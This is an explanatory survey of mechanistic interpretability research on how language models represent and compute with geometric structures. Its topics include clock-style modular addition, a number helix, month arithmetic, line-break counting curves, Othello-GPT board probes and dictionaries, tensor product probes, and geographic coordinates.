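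Relations between activations have been tested only once, and indirectly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used word analogies to show that the mapping from activations to text has compositional structure. But an analogy depends on the kind of relation between two things, such as a country and its capital, not on how far apart they are.

Oracles and NLAs both rescale activations to a standard length before reading them. If distance from zero represents how strongly something is present, as in Olah's picture of rays, the tools can detect its strength only relative to everything else in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that NLAs currently give no insight into the geometry of representations, and that some content may be "unverbalizable". But they think NLAs may be able to read information that no weighted sum can recover. A probe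 may still be the better choice for a property that researchers can specify in advance. When Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently failed to beat simple linear probes.

In a test on the four towns, an oracle might correctly report that Cedar is 50 km from Alder because it recovered the three sentences from the activations and did the arithmetic itself. Bauer and colleagues call this kind of shortcut *text inversion*, and it would give the right answer even if the model had no map. A better test would change the activation by known amounts. The study of weekday rings found a direction that makes a predicted departure time earlier or later, so researchers could shift an activation along it in small steps and see whether the hour in the description changes to match.

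## Do models compute with circles and curves?

Feature dictionaries, plots and activation oracles can show what an activation contains, but none shows whether the model meets the exploitation criterion. Researchers have studied a few tasks simple enough to trace step by step, looking for operations that depend on the arrangement. The clearest case is a small network that only does addition.

### Adding by rotation

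In modular addition, totals wrap around as on a clock, so six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 to add them, wrapping around at 113. At first it only memorized those pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. By then it was placing each number on several circles and adding by rotation.

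A twelve-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The network can't simply add these angles, because its activations contain each point's coordinates, which are the cosine and sine of the angle. It can get the coordinates of the sum from two standard identities:

cos(u + v) = cos u cos v − sin u sin v

sin(u + v) = sin u cos v + cos u sin v

The point for 8 is (−0.5, −0.87) and the point for 6 is (−1, 0). The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate *c* the score cos(u + v − 30°·c). The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 1 and 3 o'clock, and −1 for 8 o'clock.

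With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours would be only 3.2 degrees apart, and an answer that was off by one would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The trained network separates neighbours more clearly by using five circles. Going from one number to the next moves 14 places round the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places round the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and its neighbours score about −2.

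Nanda and colleagues found the identities almost exactly in the network's internal values. Along one direction, they measured 44.6 cos u cos v − 43.6 sin u sin v. The algorithm's predicted scores explain 95% of the variation in the network's actual scores. Performance fell to chance when the researchers removed the five frequencies and improved slightly when they removed all the others. The method also depends on the order of the numbers around each circle, because the same multiplications would lead to the wrong points if the numbers were shuffled. This network therefore meets the exploitation criterion.

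Other networks get the same answers with the "pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). These networks add the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The sum of the points at 240° and 180° lies in the direction of 210°, halfway between them, and doubling that angle gives 420°, which is again 60°. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can run several algorithms in parallel. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of computing the same function, which takes two positions on a circle to a third. But even in a network this small, finding the circle doesn't tell researchers which steps the network performs on it.

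### The number helix

Large language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text, and they need totals that don't wrap around. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models with six to eight billion parameters. In GPT-J, the activations for numbers vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and they also have a component that grows steadily with the number. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100 and described the activation for a number *a* as

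helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where *C* is a matrix that turns these nine values into a full activation. The first value is a position along a line, and each pair after it is a position on a circle. For 37, the positions on the four circles are 1, 2, 7 and 37, the remainders after dividing by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, they ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for *a*, and measured how much the score for the original answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34, the helix by 7.21, the nine directions of greatest variation by 6.13, and a polynomial with the same number of terms by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the helix's effect isn't just due to the flexibility of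 its formula. However, the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably captures only part of how the model represents numbers.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the sum through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position in the text. In layers 14 to 18, the *MLPs* (the parts of each layer that process one position at a time) build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. This resembles the clock algorithm, but the researchers couldn't isolate the multiplication step. They showed that the inputs and the result lie on circles, but not that the model gets from one to the other by rotation. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the other two models, the helix for the sum had less effect on the answer.

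An earlier study, *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, suggests why models use several periods. It found that the slowly varying features mainly give the approximate size of the answer, while the quickly varying ones give details such as whether it is odd or even.

### Six months after August

A model could find the month six months after August in the same way as in the clock example. The months already form a circle in activation space, so the model could rotate halfway round it to reach February.

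*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B instead uses ordinary addition. To find the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. The model's errors give a first clue that it works this way. The researchers asked about every starting month, weekday and hour, going forward by up to two full cycles, and compared questions whose answers stay within the first cycle with those whose answers wrap around.

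| Task | Accuracy without wrapping | Accuracy with wrapping |
|---|---|---|
| Months | 100% | 55.0% |
| Weekdays | 95.2% | 64.9% |
| Hours | 100% | 60.6% |

On a circle, adding four months to November takes the same rotation as adding four months to January, so wrapping past the end of the cycle shouldn't matter. Questions that wrap also tend to involve longer steps, which makes this comparison a little unfair. But even among questions with steps of up to one cycle, most of the errors came from those that wrap.

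They then used *distributed alignment search*, which learns a small set of directions for patching, to look for where the model combines the month with the number. Copying only the part of an activation that lies along these directions should change one element of the question and leave the rest unchanged. For instance, if the directions carry the starting month, copying that part from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should produce December, two months after October.

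For the months task, eight directions were enough. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position in the text, patching the starting month worked 93% of the time and patching the number worked 98%. Just after that MLP, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and patching the answer as a whole became possible. The same thing happened at the same layer for weekdays, hours and plain addition, so this MLP appears to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

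Probes could recover the month circle at the word "August" throughout the model, but at the last position they couldn't reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

In the most convincing experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied ("patched") the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly on its own. When they patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14. Over 60% of these patches from months gave the expected total, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and none made the model name a month. Month questions with totals of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, even though both mean March. A circle with twelve positions has only one point for 3 and 15, so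 the model can't have been adding on the month circle.

This patching also showed where some of the model's mistakes come from. For "twenty months after October", the total is 30 and the right answer is June. Among month questions that the model got wrong, 63% of the patches still produced the correct total. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into the right month.

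### The circles that do the adding

Layer 18 does use circles, but their periods suit decimal numbers rather than months. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of this work, breaks the sum down by remainders:

- On the circle of period 2, 6 and 8 are both at 0, which gives 0.
- On the circle of period 5, they are at 1 and 3, which gives 4.
- On the circle of period 10, they are at 6 and 8, which gives 14, or 4 after wrapping.

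These three results fit a total of 4 as well as 14, so the model needs at least one larger circle to distinguish April (4) from February (14). On a circle of period 20, for example, 6 and 8 give 14. Feucht and colleagues also found circles of period 20 and 50, and one of period 100 that mattered only for plain addition.

An MLP consists of thousands of *neurons*, units that each add some multiple of a fixed vector to the activation. The researchers picked out the 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, whose vectors lie closest to the directions that carry the answer to a sum. They then switched off either those 28 neurons or all the others in that layer's MLP. The table shows accuracy for steps of up to one cycle and for sums of numbers up to 100.

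| Task | No change | Only the 28 left on | The 28 switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |

The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, a neuron whose activity repeats every time the total rises by 5 writes to the circle of period 5. The combined output of its group points to the right place on that circle. Two neurons handle odd and even numbers. When the researchers switched off only those two, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to the numbers next to it, which have the wrong parity. The list of 28 is probably incomplete, because the researchers chose the cut-off by eye, and the remaining errors in addition came mostly from sums of two large numbers.

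Steering gave weaker evidence than the patches between tasks and the neuron experiments, because it required such large changes. Feucht and colleagues trained probes for the circles on plain sums, then used them in questions about months to set all the circles to a new total. On average the answer moved to the matching month, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between questions, with steering working for "seven months after January" but mostly failing for "three months after January". Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. *Algorithms in a real LLM*, an independent reproduction, reports that steering produced the intended answer 65% of the time for months and 55% for weekdays.

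The results for weekdays are also less consistent than those for months. The patching results make sense if the model counts Monday as 5, but steering worked best when the researchers counted Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days.

The month circle may still be useful. The study covers one model and only questions that go forward in time, and the researchers didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February. That step has to treat 2, 14 and 26 as the same month, which a circle of twelve would help with, and the circle for the answer appears in the layers that follow. The result is also compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed a model's answer by moving the starting day to another point on the weekday circle. Those experiments show that later layers identify the day from its position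 on the circle. The layers could then look up a number for that day without rotating anything.

### When to end a line

Predicting line breaks provides a better example of a model using a curve. Many documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. To predict the next break, a language model needs a count of the characters in the current line, but the tokens it receives aren't labelled with their lengths. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model usually predicted the breaks correctly.

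In the main example, lines can be up to 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin" would fit, but "aluminum" needs ten more characters, including a space and a full stop, so the model should start a new line if that word comes next.

The model first estimates the character count. Attention heads in the first two layers roughly multiply the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average length of a token, and correct for tokens that are longer or shorter. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs point in different directions, so their sum follows a curve. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model builds the twisting six-dimensional curve on which it represents the count this way. Similar heads measure the width of earlier lines, and at line breaks the model represents that width on another curve.

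Next, the model has to compare the count with the width. Attention heads compare vectors by multiplication, so if the model represented the count and the width as positions on straight lines, a head would in effect multiply 42 by 50. The product would keep growing as the line of text got longer, without marking the point where the text was nearly at full width.

Curves solve this problem because the head can rotate one of them before comparing them. Suppose both quantities lie on a circle at two degrees per character, so a count of 45 is at 90° and a width of 50 is at 100°. If a head rotates every count forward by 10°, the two points line up and the head's score peaks. The same rotation lines up a count of 75 with a width of 80, so one head can detect that five characters are left at any width. On a plain circle the peak would be broad, and the extra bends in the real curves make it sharper.

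Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this, which they call *boundary heads*. Before a boundary head acts, the vectors for count and width are at best weakly aligned, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25. After the head's weights transform them, each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head from the same layer showed almost no such pattern. A single boundary head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets together cover the whole range.

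This is strong evidence that the model uses the arrangement of its representations. The rotation works only because counts and widths follow the same order along their curves. If the model represented the counts at unrelated points, no single rotation could match both 45 with 50 and 75 with 80.

Finally, the model compares the remaining space with the length of the next word. Near the end of the model, these two quantities lie in almost perpendicular subspaces and curve only moderately, so a weighted sum can subtract one from the other. With 8 characters left and 10 needed, the result is −2, and the word won't fit. A flat boundary based on this kind of sum separated line breaks from other tokens in real text with a score of 0.91, where chance is 0.5. Some of the errors arise because the model doesn't always predict the next word correctly. This last step is therefore linear, as defenders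 of linear directions would expect.

### Testing the line-breaking account

The researchers checked this account by changing activations. When they removed the subspace that contains the count curve, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count in the "aluminum" example. From each activation *x* they subtracted *μ*₄₂, the average activation for a count of 42, and added the average for another count *c*:

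x′ = x − μ₄₂ + μ_c

This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the change was limited to the six dimensions of the curve. Changing the number of characters remaining in the same way also affected the prediction. These experiments show that the model reads the count from this subspace. The evidence that the order along the curve matters comes from the boundary heads' weights.

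The account also predicted an error nobody had been looking for. In files that record changes to computer code, the characters "@@" can mark a new place to start counting. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that some of the counting heads respond to this marker as well as to line breaks. When they inserted it into the "aluminum" example without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted the line break properly. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most had only a moderate effect on the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. The most disruptive pairs were mostly symbols from code, and pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to do more damage.

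Parts of the process remain unexplained, such as how the model arrives at one line width when earlier lines differ in length, and how it handles words made of several tokens. It is also unclear how common this mechanism is. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the task with openly available models, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks.

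Gurnee and colleagues think that describing the count as a curve and describing it with ten atoms from a feature dictionary can both be true. With the atoms, a boundary head is described by listing how strongly it connects each of them to each atom for line width. They consider this list needlessly complicated and call the added complexity a "complexity tax". Describing the head as a single rotation avoids most of it.

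How easily a researcher can see a shape is weak evidence of whether a model computes with it. The month circle appears in a simple plot, but Llama 3.1 8B doesn't use it to add. It uses other circles, unrelated to the calendar, which Feucht and colleagues found by first locating the part of the activation that changes the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single linear probe predicts the character count so well that a researcher might never look for the curve that the boundary heads rotate.

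## What probes and dictionaries recover of a game board

A board game is a good test of how much the standard tools miss. The moves so far determine what is on every square, so researchers can check each reading against the real board. The board also has a layout, so they can test whether a tool that reads every square correctly has also recovered which squares are next to each other.

Most of this work uses Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then flip to the player's colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

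### A network that sees only moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Nothing in the input indicates that there is a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that discs flip. The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, so it predicts legal moves rather than good ones. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

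Memorizing games can't explain this. Every game starts with one of four opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the model without the games that start with one of those moves. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but its error rate was still only 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer. They got about 27% wrong on an untrained network, so training the network seemed to have made little difference. Nonlinear probes had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but never below 25% on the untrained one. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

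The researchers edited this representation to test whether the network uses it. They chose a square, such as E6, and adjusted the activation in small steps until the nonlinear probe read E6 as black instead of white. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers also receive information from before the edit, which could undo it. The network then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board.

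### From black and white to mine and yours

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes neurons that were active on every other move. One of them responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. Black normally plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 one of the player's own.

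The network predicts moves for both sides, so "mine" and "yours" suit its task better than "black" and "white". To see what this does to a linear probe, let *s* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. Suppose the activation contains *s* and *t*. The disc is black whenever *s* and *t* have the same sign:

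| *s* | *t* | Disc |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | black |
| −1 | −1 | black |
| 1 | −1 | white |
| −1 | 1 | white |

If these four cases are plotted as the corners of a square, the black ones are diagonally opposite each other, so no straight line separates them from the white ones. A linear probe for "mine" only has to read *s*. A nonlinear probe can combine *s* and *t* to get the colour, and Nanda suspects that the original probes did this. If so, the probes, rather than the network, computed which discs were black.

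Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels systematically in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The table shows the accuracy of each type of probe at its best layer.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

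Editing the network's representation of the board also became simpler. To turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player about to move, the researchers added the "mine" direction for that square to the activation at each layer. They then counted errors, meaning illegal moves the network predicted and legal moves it missed. With no edit, its predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors when scored against the changed board. The linear edit reduced this to 0.10, and the earlier nonlinear method reduced it to 0.12. When the edit removed a disc instead, the linear method left an average of 0.02 errors and the nonlinear method left 0.11.

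The result also settled a disagreement. According to Nanda, Olah had predicted that the probes were computing the board from something linear, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, thought the representation itself was nonlinear. This is good evidence for the linear representation hypothesis because the experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis. It also shows that a linear probe can fail because researchers looked for the wrong property, even when a weighted sum of the activations can recover the board.

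A network's size may affect whether it uses the board information it contains to choose moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes can also read the board in a one-layer version of the network, but that this version doesn't use the information when choosing moves. A version with four layers and one attention head per layer does use it.

Even the full network may not always rely on the whole board. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Late in a game few squares are empty, and most of those may be legal moves, so a shortcut could be enough to predict them. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board in these late positions, its predictions still changed to match the edited board, with only 0.11 errors on average. The network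 may therefore be using the board and a shortcut together.

### How much of the accuracy requires tracking the flips

An accuracy of 75% looks like partial success. Whether it is depends on how well one could do without following the game, and Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to check. The *floor* is the score that a predictor can reach from some deliberately limited information. The *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the useful figure is how much of it a probe recovers:

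share = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's floor for Othello uses who placed each disc but ignores every flip, and it gets 80% of the squares right. The ceiling is 100%, because the moves determine the board. In this reanalysis, the linear black-and-white probe scored 74%, which is below the floor, so its share of the gap between floor and ceiling is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or −30%. With the labels "mine" and "yours", the floor is 81%, the linear probe scores 99%, and the share is 92% when calculated from unrounded accuracies. This share is much stronger evidence than the raw accuracy that the activations linearly encode the effects of flips.

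Garg's nonlinear black-and-white probe recovered only 45% of the headroom, equivalent to an accuracy of about 89%. The original nonlinear probes reached 98.3% accuracy, or over 90% of the headroom by the same formula. The lower figure may therefore reflect how Garg trained the probe more than anything about the network.

Probes outside board games also need to be compared with a floor. Some widely cited probes read a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations with 94% to 98% accuracy. The floor, a simple classifier that sees only the words of the conversation, gets 92% to 98%. The conversations came from role-play designed to reveal these attributes, so the probes' scores can't show whether the model represents them. Probes for truth beat the floor by much more. When Garg trained the floor on statements about which number is larger and tested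 it on Spanish–English translations, it got 49% right, about what guessing would give, while the published probes got 97%.

The ceiling on a probe's score matters when the input doesn't determine the answer. In a statistical task that Garg designed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the new data revealed less about the answer. The probe recovered 78% of the headroom before the change and 82% after it, so the lower R² doesn't show that the model's representation got worse.

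These figures depend on what information the floor can use, and figures computed against different floors measure different things. Like other probe scores, they don't show whether the network uses the information the probe recovers.

### What dictionaries find without labels

Since a feature dictionary needs no labels, it is a fairer test of whether researchers could find the board without already knowing about it.

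The first results, in early 2024, were discouraging. Researchers trained a dictionary of 1,024 atoms on their own copy of Othello-GPT and looked for atoms that each indicated the state of one square. Linear probes could read 180 such states well, but the dictionary had good atoms for only nine. All nine indicated whether a square was empty, which doesn't require tracking flips. Changes to the training raised the count to 33, the figure *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models* gives for this approach.

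A count like this assumes that each square state should have its own atom. Suppose instead that an atom is active only when A1 and B1 both hold my discs. Whenever it is active, A1 is mine, so its *precision* for "A1 is mine" is 100%. But if it is active in only 30% of the positions where A1 is mine, its *recall* is 30%. Researchers often combine the two in an *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.3 / 1.3 = 0.46

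This atom alone detects A1 poorly, but a few similar atoms, each for a different pattern that includes A1, could together cover nearly every case. The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations, as in Smith's "red circle" example.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) therefore used two measures in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. *Coverage* takes the F1 score of the best single atom for each square state and averages these scores. *Board reconstruction* uses the atoms together. The researchers labeled each atom with every square state that it predicted with at least 95% precision. On new games, they rebuilt the board from the labels of the active atoms and computed the F1 score of the reconstruction.

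Researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess network of the same design. The chess network learned from written records of 16 million human games, and 99.8% of the moves it predicts are legal. The table shows the best scores.

| Method | Othello, coverage | Othello, reconstruction | Chess, coverage | Chess, reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
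| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The dictionaries captured most of the board but spread it over many atoms. Linear probes did better, especially in chess, and Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the dictionaries miss some of what the networks represent.

The reconstruction scores also depend heavily on prior knowledge of the game, because the researchers needed the real boards to label the atoms. They used only activations from just before white's moves, so that "white" always meant "mine". They could do this because others had already found the right labels. Someone who had the atoms but had never seen an Othello board would find them much harder to interpret.

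The coverage scores may be misleading for a different reason. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, point out that the scoring method leaves out empty squares in Othello but still divides by all 192 square states, so no dictionary can score above 0.667. If this applies to the 0.52 in the table, the average over the states actually scored is 0.78. The probes' 0.99 is above 0.667, so it can't come from the same calculation, and the gap in coverage may be smaller than it looks.

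Dictionaries can also find patterns that a square-by-square probe would miss. One atom in the chess network was active when a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces were. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that early layers of Othello-GPT capture fixed properties such as the edges of the board, while later layers track the changing discs. It concludes that dictionaries give a more robust picture of how features combine, and that linear probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. This is compatible with the scores in the table, since a probe can be better at detecting a property chosen in advance and still miss properties it wasn't trained to detect.

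### Detecting illegal moves

Cao and colleagues probed Othello-GPT for the rules of the game, not just positions. They fed it moves that were illegal because the square was occupied, no discs were trapped, or only the other player could make them. A linear probe trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves with a score of 0.94, where chance is 0.5.

They also built a detector that needs no labels. It measures how far the activation *z* travels from one move to the next:

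d = ‖z_t − z_{t−1}‖

The detector compares this distance with the usual one at the same stage of a legal game, then looks for a change between the four moves before a given point and the four that start there. After an illegal move, the distance tends to be unusually small. The detector scored 0.68. When Cao and colleagues measured the distance between lists of atom strengths instead of activations, the best of eight kinds of dictionary raised the score to 0.75.

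The detector based on activations is far from a usable alarm. It flagged 37% of legal moves even at the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error. Its partial success is still notable because it uses only a distance between activations and needs no names for squares, discs or rules. It can detect the disruption caused by an illegal move even if no single atom represents that disruption.

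### Squares, colours and a binding matrix

Linear probes read the board using 192 directions, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. These directions, as a list, don't show that "A1 is mine" and "A1 is empty" concern the same square, or that "A1 is mine" and "B1 is mine" concern the same owner. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) introduces a probe that separates squares from what is on them.

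They used an idea that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky published in 1990, the *tensor product representation*. It describes a structure as a set of *roles*, here the squares, and the *fillers* that occupy them, here "mine", "yours" and "empty". Each role has a vector *r* and each filler a vector *f*. To bind a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of *r* by every entry of *f*, which gives a grid of numbers written *rf*ᵀ. Adding the grids for all the squares gives the *binding matrix* for the whole board:

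B = r₁f₁ᵀ + r₂f₂ᵀ + … + r₆₄f₆₄ᵀ

Here *f*₁ is the vector for whatever is on square 1, and so on. A board with only two squares, A1 and B1, shows how this works. Give them these vectors:

- Squares: A1 = (1, 0), B1 = (0, 1)
- Fillers: mine = (1, 1), yours = (1, −1), empty = (−1, 0)

Suppose A1 holds one of my discs and B1 holds one of yours. Binding "mine" to A1 gives a grid with the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0). Binding "yours" to B1 gives a grid with the rows (0, 0) and (1, −1). The sum of the two grids, *B*, has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1).

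Reading a square means computing *r*ᵀ*Bf* for each filler and picking the highest score. For A1, *r*ᵀ*B* is (1, 1), which scores 2 for "mine", 0 for "yours" and −1 for "empty". For B1, it is (1, −1), which scores 0, 2 and −1. Swapping the two discs would swap the rows of *B*. Adding up the vectors for A1, B1, "mine" and "yours" would give the same total either way, so the sum couldn't record which disc was where.

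In this example the squares' vectors are perpendicular, so each square has its own row and no two squares are more alike than any others. If B1's vector were (0.6, 0.8) instead, the rows of *B* would be (1.6, 0.4) and (0.8, −0.8). Both squares would still be read correctly, but the right answer would score 2 and the runner-up 1.2. The two squares' vectors would overlap, and on a larger board the pattern of overlaps could reflect the board's layout.

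Lee and colleagues' probe learns a vector for each square, a vector for each filler, and a linear map that turns Othello-GPT's activation into *B*. It reached 99% accuracy with 52 numbers for each square and two for each filler. The probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the 192 separate directions. When Cao and colleagues retrained both kinds of probe, they got 99.2% accuracy for this one and 99.4% for the separate directions.

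The division into squares and fillers seems to capture something real about the 192 directions. To check whether the directions were just redundant enough for any method to compress them, Lee and colleagues applied a standard compression method that doesn't distinguish squares from fillers. With about as many parameters as the new probe, this method reached only 85% accuracy, and it needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%.

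The probe's square vectors partly reproduce the layout of the board, although the probe was given no information about where the squares were. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of these were actual neighbours on the board, and most of the others were in the same row, column or diagonal. They also tested how well the number of rows and columns between two squares predicts how similar their vectors are, and repeated the test on two artificial baselines.

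| What the probe learned from | R² |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 0.54 |
| Real positions, encoded with random vectors | 0.24 |
| Boards with random contents | 0.03 |

The middle row shows that part of the layout comes from the game's statistics. Neighbouring squares tend to have related contents, so a probe with too few dimensions can score better by giving them similar vectors. The higher figure for Othello-GPT indicates that its activations also contribute to the layout. That contribution might still come from the statistics, since the network could have compressed related squares together, as Prieto and colleagues' small network did with the months.

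### Whether separate directions lose the layout

The 192 directions preserve the layout as long as researchers keep them as vectors. Lee and colleagues used their new probe to compute the direction for each square and filler, and found it close to the one an ordinary linear probe had learned separately. With 64 numbers per square instead of 52, the two matched almost perfectly, because the new probe was then just another way of writing the same directions. Someone with only the 192 vectors could therefore recover some of the layout by comparing their angles.

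When researchers replace the vectors with labels and answers, they lose the layout. People can recognize a board in the list "A1 mine, A2 empty, B1 yours" only because they already know how squares A1, A2 and B1 are arranged. Propositional probes would have the same limitation unless they also reported how the squares relate.

Feature dictionaries can hide shared structure in the same way. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) approximated language models' activations for sentences such as "the actor will see the chef" with tensor products, using the subject, verb and object as roles. For three large language models, this explained more than 60% of the variation in activations at the end of the sentence. They could build linear probes and dictionaries from each approximation that performed about as well as conventionally trained ones. In such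 a dictionary, the atoms for "actor as subject" and "actor as object" both contain the vector for "actor", but two separate labels would not show that. Zhang and McCoy had to choose the roles themselves. Lee and colleagues also say their method is limited because it requires knowing the structure in advance.

It is less clear that Othello-GPT uses the arrangement of the square vectors. Lee and colleagues used the binding matrix to edit one or several squares of the board at a time, and the network's moves changed to match with almost no errors. This shows that the network uses what is on each square. The exploitation criterion also requires some operation to depend on how similar the squares' vectors are. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network represents the board as a tensor product, and they leave its mechanisms to later work.

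The network must use the layout somewhere, because legal moves depend on straight lines of squares. The neuron that Nanda examined suggests one way it could do this. The neuron seemed to respond when C0 was empty, D1 held an opponent's disc and E2 held one of the player's own. These squares are next to each other on a diagonal, so this pattern makes C0 a legal move. Cao and colleagues describe later work that found neurons for this rule concentrated in layers 5 and 6.

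Such a neuron needs to combine only three of the 192 directions, and it would work just as well if every square's vector were perpendicular to all the others. If much of the network works this way, it stores the layout mainly in the weights that determine which squares each neuron combines. Someone examining only activations could then read every disc on the board but find only traces of the layout.

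## Maps of places, scenes and probabilities

Ordinary text doesn't refer to one fixed layout the way moves in a board game do, but a language model can usually answer that Oslo is north of Rome. It might have learned this as a separate fact about the two cities, or it might represent each city at a position, so that the answer follows from the positions, as it does on the map of the four towns. Researchers can often read coordinates off a model's activations, but that alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

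### Latitude and longitude from place names

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2 models to predict the latitude and longitude of named places. They used 39,585 place names from around the world, and separate sets for the United States and New York City. They also fitted probes for dates, such as when a historical figure died. The table shows R² for the largest model on names left out of the fitting.

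| Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places, United States | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places, New York City | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| News headlines | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Nonlinear probes did hardly any better than linear ones, so a weighted sum of the model's activations recovers most of the information the probes can extract. Asking the model for the latitude and longitude before giving the place's name made little difference to the probes' accuracy, but putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it.

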